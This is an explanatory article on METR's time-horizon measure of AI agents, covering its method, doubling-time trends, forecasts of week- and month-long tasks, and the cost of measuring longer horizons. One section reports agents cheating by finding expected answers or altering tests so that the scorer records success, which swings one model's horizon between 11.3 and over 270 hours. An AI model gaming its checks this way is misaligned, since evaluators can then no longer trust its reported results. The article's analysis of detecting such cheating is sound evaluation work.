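# Extending the trend in AI agent time horizons to month-long tasks and transformative AI

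## What is a time horizon, and what does extending its trend involve?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and look at the results until it submits an answer. A horizon of one hour at 50% means the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a competent professional an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of the leading models shows horizons growing from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026, doubling at a fairly steady rate.

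Because the trend has been steady, people use it to make forecasts. If horizons keep doubling at the same rate, we can calculate when agents will be able to do a week's work, and then a month's. Some forecasters also use the trend to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

### How METR estimates a horizon

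Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which they count a model's successes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains that the problems in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard. Models therefore go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them in a short time, and comparing models across many years requires switching between benchmarks. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tasks on one scale. Rein also hopes that this captures something other than expertise, because models can solve olympiad mathematics that few people can, yet still fail at slightly complicated errands. Time is a rough measure of the number of actions a task requires.

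*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method for measuring time horizons. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy tester run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and named it Time Horizon 1.1. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

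METR hires people with about five years' experience in those fields and times them. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) statistical re-examination of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow worker distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

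The agents then get the same instructions, several separate runs at each task, and an automatic scorer that records success or failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to its successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. Written as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve that Kwa and colleagues use is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

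where t is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies h and β for each agent. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β says how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the agent succeeds four times in five, and it is always shorter.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters a good deal for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. It would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks, 31% of 40-hour tasks and 12% of 167-hour tasks, though METR has hardly any tasks long enough to test the last two figures. So an agent has some chance of completing tasks well beyond its horizon. OpenAI's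 o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper, succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research institute that tracks AI trends, is therefore loose in describing the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete.

### Reading a 16-hour horizon

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that people have often misread the chart. One example illustrates the two most common mistakes.

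A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human professional, and the agent's own running time doesn't enter the calculation. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours might be given a programming job that takes a hired professional 16 hours, or two working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its chart, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If this agent completes the job four times faster than the professional, it finishes in four hours. An agent that runs for 16 hours, or for a week, may have a horizon of any length.

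An agent with a 16-hour time horizon will probably succeed reliably on some tasks that take a professional 16 hours and fail on others however often it tries, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

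The set of tasks also contains only the kinds of work that METR tests. These tasks come with full instructions and a checkable answer, both of which most jobs lack. Success varies widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of agents at work inside the company, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

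METR's timings come from people who are new to the project, so the 16 hours are closer to a freelancer's than to a long-time employee's. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own software issues to outside contractors and to the code's maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, corresponds to about one to three hours of work for someone who knows the system, such as a senior engineer on the project.

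METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### The series to spring 2026

The figures below are 50% horizons with 95% intervals. The first four rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January with the enlarged suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR. The last row is METR's measurement from May 2026.

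| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
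| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The January figures are slightly out of date because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. The last row is a lower bound because the suite has few tasks that long, and METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements with longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work-week on these tasks, according to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

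METR estimates the doubling time, the calendar time in which the best horizon doubles, by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Their estimate for the 80% horizon was 204 days, so the two lines are nearly parallel, and the 80% horizon reaches any given length a little over two doublings after the 50% horizon does.

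The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons depends on the starting year. In METR's January 2026 data, it was about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of that drop comes from the tasks METR added to its suite, which it thinks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The recent acceleration is probably real, but its estimated size depends on which tasks METR added.

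### The formula and the choices behind it

If horizons go on doubling at a constant rate, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time. Turned round, the time it takes to reach a length L is D × log₂(L/H₀), which is the number of doublings still to go multiplied by the time each one takes. The usual targets are lengths of skilled human work: 40 hours for a work-week, 167 for a work-month and 2,000 for a work-year. Starting from 16 hours, a work-week is 1.3 doublings away, a work-month 3.4 and a work-year 7.

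Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours, although a calendar month has more than 700. They include only working hours because the scale is based on how long tasks take people, and people do not work around the clock.

Using the formula requires choosing a starting value, a doubling time and a shape for the curve. A forecast Cotra made in January 2026 illustrates the first two choices. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and by March she judged her forecast much too conservative.

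Extrapolated time horizons depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If a time horizon of 320 minutes is extrapolated to the end of 2026, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 22 hours, while one of 89 days gives over 120 hours. METR's January table supports both doubling times, and they differ only because the fitted trend lines begin in different years.

An error in the starting value does less harm than an error in the doubling time, because it shifts every later date by the same amount. The starting value is still hard to estimate. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a work-month. Such errors tend to push all models in the same direction, because they come from tasks that happen to be easy or hard for AI in general, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any one point on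 it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this view. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would shift the forecast dates by about three and a half months if horizons double every 89 days, or about eight months if they double every 196 days. The doubling time could also change if METR's harder tasks went to stronger workers, a bias the post does not test.

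The data help least in choosing the shape of the trend. If the doubling time D is constant, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the projected dates come sooner; if each takes longer, the line on the logarithmic plot bends downward. METR found that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight-line increase or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. Nguyen and Fithian add that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential is a pattern in the results and not built into the method. Nothing in the method guarantees that the pattern will continue.

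The uncertainty bands on such projections usually omit uncertainty about the shape of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends fitted lines to a work-day, week, month and year, and computes its bands by randomly resampling the list of models 10,000 times. Those bands reflect which models are on the list, but not uncertainty in METR's tasks or any future bend in the line. Kwa and colleagues are most uncertain about future changes in the trend and whether the results carry over to real work, and their error bars include neither.

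To predict when transformative AI will arrive, and not just when AI will complete month-long software tasks, a forecaster needs a threshold, meaning a claim that AI with a time horizon of a certain length, at a certain success rate, would transform the economy. Kwa and colleagues chose one work-month, roughly the time after which a new employee starts to be useful, and other forecasters chose different lengths. Forecasters cannot get the threshold from the formula, and their dates are sensitive to it. Moving the threshold from a work-week to a work-year adds 5.6 doublings, which take about 16 months at the fast rate and three years at the slow one.

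## When do published projections expect week-long and month-long tasks?

Published projections put the 50% horizon at a work-week between late 2026 and 2028, and at a work-month between 2027 and 2030. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, already has a horizon of about a work-week, so several of the work-week projections were too late. The work-month dates are still forecasts, and they differ mostly because forecasters fit their lines to different years and require different success rates.

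### METR's dates from 2025

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend to a work-month. They concluded that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, provided the results carry over to real software work. Their central date is mid-2029, and the formula from the previous section gives a similar date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model when the paper first appeared, had a horizon of about an hour. A work-month is 7.4 doublings longer, which would take a little over four years at 207 days per doubling.

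The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 around this date, while its closing discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), an Argentine news report on the first version of the paper, gives late 2028 to early 2031. The range ending in mid-2030 fits best with the rest of the analysis, where the 80% interval is about two years wide. The interval is that narrow because the data make a doubling time much longer than eight months unlikely. All three ranges assume that the trend continues.

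Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to the 2024 and 2025 models alone. On that trend, AI reaches tasks that take a month of work much sooner, with half the probability falling in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven models.

The paper gives no separate date for week-long tasks, but the same trend line implies one. A work-week (40 hours) is about two doublings shorter than a work-month (167 hours), so at 207 days per doubling, the line reaches 40 hours in spring 2028, about 14 months before it reaches 167.

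### The projections of 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that horizons double roughly every four months. If this continues, it said, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. That projection is cautious for the 50% horizon. A horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 that doubles every four months would pass 70 hours by the start of 2027 and reach about 600 hours, or more than three work-months, by the end of that year.

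"Weeks" better describes the 80% horizon. The strongest model METR measured in spring 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to *The Customer Is the Builder*. At Anthropic's pace, that horizon would grow to about 15 hours at the start of 2027 and nearly three work-weeks by the end of the year.

In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Extrapolating the 80% horizon gives a similar date. Growing from 3.1 hours to two work-months takes 6.8 doublings, which would end in July 2028 at four months per doubling. The match may be a coincidence, and research projects are a harder target than METR's software tasks. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update,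 models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

*The Customer Is the Builder*, dated October 2026, gives the most explicit dates. It fits one line to models since 2023 and another to models since 2019, at both 50% and 80% success, and excludes any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The table lists its dates with the others.

| Projection | Made | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Success rate | Week-long tasks | Month-long tasks |
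| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | March 2025 | about 1 hour | 207 days | 50% | spring 2028 (calculated) | mid-2029 |
| Kwa and colleagues, models of 2024–25 | March 2025 | about 1 hour | shorter | 50% | – | 2027, perhaps late 2026 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | – | about 4 months | – | 2027 ("weeks") | – |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | – | – | – | – | mid-2028 (research projects) |
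| *The Customer Is the Builder*, models since 2023 | October 2026 | fitted line, about 11 hours in April 2026 (calculated) | 129 days | 50% | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| Same, models since 2019 | October 2026 | fitted line | about 6 months (calculated) | 50% | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| Same, models since 2023 | October 2026 | fitted line | about 4.5 months (calculated) | 80% | – | September 2028 |
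| Same, models since 2019 | October 2026 | fitted line | about 6.7 months (calculated) | 80% | – | August 2030 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* gives four dates for month-long tasks that span almost three years, although all four come from the same METR data. Starting the fit in 2019 instead of 2023 delays the date for 50% success by 14 months and the date for 80% success by 23 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds a year in the 2023 fit and 21 months in the 2019 fit. The paper's interval for its September 2027 date, April 2027 to February 2028, is much narrower than the spread of the four dates.

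The 80% lines reach a work-year in January 2030 and August 2032. The authors describe all these dates as extrapolations of benchmark performance. An agent that can complete a month-long test task may still be unable to deliver software that someone can deploy and maintain.

### A worked example

Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's original chart, had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to a 167-hour work-month takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Faisal reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months, which would put a work-month about 12 months later, in spring 2027. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in 2025, it would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

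The starting value is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows the calculation repeated from both ends of that interval, using a doubling time of four months.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to a work-week | Time to a work-month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 5 months | 14 months |
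| 16 hours | 7 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours | 4 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 55 hours | 4 months | already passed | 6 months |

A work-month is 4.3 doublings away from a time horizon of 8.5 hours and arrives in September 2027. It is 1.6 doublings away from a time horizon of 55 hours and would have arrived in October 2026. These dates are about 11 months apart, nearly the same as the gap between the fast and slow doubling times.

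For work-year tasks, the doubling time matters more than the starting horizon. Agents would reach a work-year horizon in 25 months at the fast rate and 49 months at the slow rate, a difference of two years, while the choice of starting horizon still shifts the date by 11 months. Better measurements of current models would therefore help a good deal with forecasts of month-long tasks, but less with forecasts of year-long ones.

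The worked example starts from the best model's horizon, whereas *The Customer Is the Builder* starts from a line fitted to many models. In April 2026 that line stood at about 11 hours, well below the best model's 16. With the same doubling time of 129 days, starting from 16 hours gives a work-month in June 2027 instead of September. Starting from the latest model gives earlier dates whenever that model is above the line, but it relies heavily on a single measurement. A fitted line is steadier, but it lags behind if progress has recently sped up.

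The formula also describes a smooth curve, while horizons rise in steps as companies release new models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon, an increase that would take more than four months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A work-month date of spring 2027 could easily be a few months off because of when a company releases its next model. METR also measures only some models and can take weeks to publish a result, so a model may pass a threshold well before anyone outside its developer knows.

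### How the forecasts have fared

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work-week is close to the middle case of the worked example, in which a horizon of 16 hours in April doubles every four months and reaches 38 hours by September. At the same doubling time, starting from 8.5 hours gives 20 hours and starting from 55 gives 131. Starting from 16 hours with a doubling time of seven months gives only 26. The Astra figure is second-hand and comes from METR's longer tasks, so it may not be strictly comparable with the 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

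The main trend line in METR's 2025 paper was much too slow. It projected a horizon of about five hours for September 2026, roughly an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's, and a work-week horizon some 20 months after that model's release. Its central date for a work-month, mid-2029, could still prove right, but only if progress slows sharply. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, so each would have to take more than 16 months. The slower line in *The Customer Is the Builder* reaches a work-month in November 2028, which would require doublings of about 13 months. METR has never measured a rate that slow over any long period. The line through the models of 2024 and 2025 has been more accurate, though Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it.

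An exponential that fits past models well can soon underestimate new ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* tested this by fitting a line only to the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with later models. All eight later models had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. That is almost two doublings, so the line was more than half a year late. The choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the gap, according to the paper. Its December 2026 date for a work-week came from models since 2023 and was only about three months late.

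Ajeya Cotra forecast over a much shorter range, and in March 2026 she raised her January guess for the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100. She thought the measurement behind Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure was noisy, so she also considered its results on the 19 tasks in METR's suite estimated to take people more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. It no longer seemed plausible to her that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

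GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is above Cotra's January median and at her 80th percentile, with some of the year still to go. Her March guess looks slightly high. It implied a doubling time of about three and a half months from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. If the best horizon keeps doubling at that rate from 40 hours, it will be around 85 hours at the end of December. A strong release in the last weeks of the year could still bring it above 100 hours, if METR can measure it. Cotra doubted in March that METR would be able to create enough long tasks to measure a horizon that long.

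*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, correctly calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It also forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable fraction of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can multiply that use quickly only while it is a small share of the total. Faisal's figure shows no slowdown so far, but the forecast has another year to run. If it is correct, the earlier work-month dates are too early.

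Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, had AI completing tasks of several months by about now. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd worked from an index of model capabilities that Anthropic uses internally, so his estimate gives some independent support for a horizon of about a work-week.

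A more current estimate restarts the formula from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon. A work-month is just over two doublings longer, which takes seven months at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one, so the 50% horizon would reach a work-month between April and November 2027. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If that gap persists, the 80% horizon would reach a work-month between January 2028 and spring 2029.

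### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

All these dates are for tasks like METR's, which Naam argues badly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the tasks that agents complete at Google take people about nine minutes. At OpenAI they take about 16 minutes, after Naam's correction for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates are 41 times longer than the figure for Google and 33 times longer than the one for OpenAI.

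Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that this accounts for up to a factor of ten out of the 33, which would leave a factor of about three to be explained by messier instructions, shifting goals and results that are hard to check.

If horizons at work grew as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, the gap would delay the dates by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each or about three years at seven months each. Naam's more serious claim is that horizons at work are growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Four months is only about one doubling at the fast rate, so this is little evidence for estimating a growth rate. If the difference persists,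 though, the gap will keep widening, and forecasters could not convert a benchmark date to a workplace date by adding a fixed delay.

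## Can horizons of weeks and months be measured?

METR can roughly measure horizons of about a work-week, but nobody has yet reliably measured a horizon of a month. To show that an agent's horizon is no longer than a month, researchers need tasks of several months that the agent fails. They also need to know how long those tasks take people. Few such tasks exist, and timing people on them is slow and expensive.

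### Why the upper bound disappears

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent solves and some that it fails. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has many short tasks, but only five of its 228 take people 16 hours or more. The longest take about 30 hours, according to the journalist Timothy Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. One of the hardest is fixing a control algorithm so that a four-wheeled robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

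The success curve from the first section shows why 30-hour tasks aren't long enough. With a β of 0.86, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 37% of them. It should fail about three in four tasks that take people 57 hours, and the suite has no tasks that long.

Five tasks are also too few to tell a long horizon from a much longer one. Suppose all five take people 20 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 45% of such tasks, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon on about 73%. The chance of exactly three successes out of five is 28% for both agents, so that result would not distinguish a horizon of two working days from one of eight. METR runs each agent six times on every task, but the repeats add little information because an agent often succeeds on a task every time or never.

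Results on shorter tasks help only slightly. The two agents would succeed on about 92% and 97% of one-hour tasks, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. METR has a similar reason for not reporting 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

The published intervals have widened as this reasoning predicts. The last two columns show how far each end of the 95% interval is from the estimate.

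| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

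The lower end of the interval has stayed at roughly half the estimate because METR has many tasks that these models solve. The upper end has moved further from the estimate since Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but METR treats its 16-hour estimate as a minimum, so this doesn't mean the measurement is better.

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 partly to fix this problem, and at first it worked. METR reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, and the upper end for that model was again several times the estimate.

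Ordinary benchmarks have a maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Lee notes that scores can't go much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise. METR's horizon has no maximum and can keep rising after the suite runs out of hard enough tasks, but it then depends heavily on a handful of tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, the figure before METR's March correction, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Going from 8 to 20 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at 3.6 months per doubling.

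### Three horizons for one model

The shortage of long tasks also makes the result depend on how METR treats cheating. An agent cheats when it gets the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and correct the scores.

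METR's 50% horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, depends heavily on how cheating attempts are scored. The estimate is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours under a third treatment. METR does not consider the figures robust.

Neither counting every cheat as a failure nor counting cheats as successes gives a good estimate of an agent's ability. The first can understate it, because an agent that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, and the second credits the agent with work it didn't do. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so changing two or three scores can decide where the upper part of the curve goes. The choice would matter less if the suite had a hundred long tasks and the agent cheated on a few.

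The effect on forecasts is large. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon is 14 months of progress away from a work-month horizon, a model with a 71-hour horizon is a little over four months away, and a model with a 270-hour horizon has already passed it.

### METR's longer tasks

METR responded by building a new suite, TH2, with longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published the first results on 20 November 2026, in the capability update that put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work-week. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite and that more of them are open-ended. Where the new tasks fall on the time-horizon scale depends on estimates of how long people would need to complete them.

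The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the new chart, and Faisal takes it from the technology news site The Information. The old chart gave roughly four months, and the difference between the two is small compared with the uncertainty about either number.

In April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 held the record, Lee could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real or came from noisy measurements at the top of METR's range. The new suite helps answer that question. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, horizons doubled 1.7 times in the seven months after Opus 4.6, or about once every four months. That is close to the pace Lee was unsure about in April, and the longer tasks make the measurement less noisy. But this compares results from two suites, and METR's change of suite in January moved the estimated doubling time by 20 days or more.

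It is also unclear whether human time still predicts how hard a task is for AI when a suite includes longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship is uneven even among the 228 tasks of the old suite, and they recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include such diagnostics and explain how they estimated the difficulty of their tasks.

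METR's update also covers work that has no automatic scorer. In one test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The same Newsroom America article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second, which quotes METR's own rating, suggests that the headline about useless evaluations is too harsh on the newest models. Either way, two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

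METR used similar tests two months earlier to assess, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access and chose five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

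Tasks like these don't fit easily on a time scale. A person can always make the speedrun a little faster, so the task is never complete and has no completion time. Researchers can rank the results or compare them with what a person achieves in a fixed number of hours, but this measures quality at a given length, not a time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

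This matters more as horizons lengthen, because long jobs are less likely to have checkable answers. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, its goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Employers have trouble judging a month of a person's work for the same reasons. METR also excludes jobs that people could split into independent pieces, which rules out many ordinary month-long projects. A suite of month-long tasks that are indivisible, fully specified and automatically scored would therefore contain rather unusual work, even if METR could afford to build it.

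### What timing people on month-long tasks would cost

The obvious way to measure a month-long horizon is to pay people to complete month-long tasks, as METR did with shorter ones. Suppose a suite has 20 such tasks and three people attempt each. The 60 attempts, at 167 hours each, would take about 10,000 hours of skilled work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, each attempt would cost $16,700 and the whole set about $1 million. Lee gives $50 an hour as the minimum METR pays, which would halve the total.

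The real cost would probably be higher because METR's human times come only from successful attempts. Some people will give up on a month-long task or deliver something that fails the test. If one attempt in three fails, getting three successes for each of the 20 tasks takes about 90 attempts and $1.5 million. Writing and checking the tasks would cost extra.

A large AI company could easily pay this. OpenAI reports that in October its researchers at the 90th percentile of usage used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, more than one month-long human attempt would cost. Paying would be harder for METR, a non-profit, and Lee expects that it would also struggle to recruit experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs to make time.

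Even with enough money, the work takes months. Sixty people working full time could finish in one month, but someone who keeps a job and spends ten hours a week on the task would need 17 weeks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best agents' horizon would more than double in that time, so METR would have to commission month-long tasks while that horizon was still a week or two.

Measuring a one-month horizon would also require tasks longer than one month, for the same reason that measuring a 16-hour horizon requires tasks longer than 30 hours. On the curve with a β of 0.86, an agent with a one-month (167-hour) horizon fails three times in four on tasks that take people about 600 hours. Paying three people to do each of 20 such tasks would cost about $3.6 million at $100 an hour. Each attempt would take a person three and a half months of full-time work, and the best horizon would have doubled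 again by then.

Running the agents is a smaller obstacle. An agent that works four times as fast as people would finish a 167-hour task in about 42 hours of continuous running, and METR can run many copies in parallel. But METR has to limit how much computing each attempt may use, and on longer tasks a limit that is too low could make a capable agent appear incapable.

### Estimated human times

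METR's main substitute for measured human times is experts' estimates, which it already uses for most of its long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. OpenAI also uses estimates to sort its internal research tasks by length.

Expert estimates of human times are good enough for some purposes. If experts guess too high on some tasks and too low on others, the errors partly cancel. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around horizons by only 14%. If the estimates are off by the same factor on every task, the doubling time doesn't change, as the first section explained.

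Errors in experts' estimates of task length distort the measured doubling time if they grow with the length of the task. If experts judge eight-hour tasks correctly but think 320-hour tasks take 160 hours, an agent whose horizon rises from eight to 320 hours will appear to have gone through 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 2.9 months. If experts instead think 80-hour tasks take 160 hours, the true doubling time would be 4.7 months. Ruling out either error requires timing people on some of the longest tasks.

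Measured times are also biased, because they leave out the people who failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or roughly half a doubling. The correction could be larger for month-long tasks, because more people would probably fail at them.

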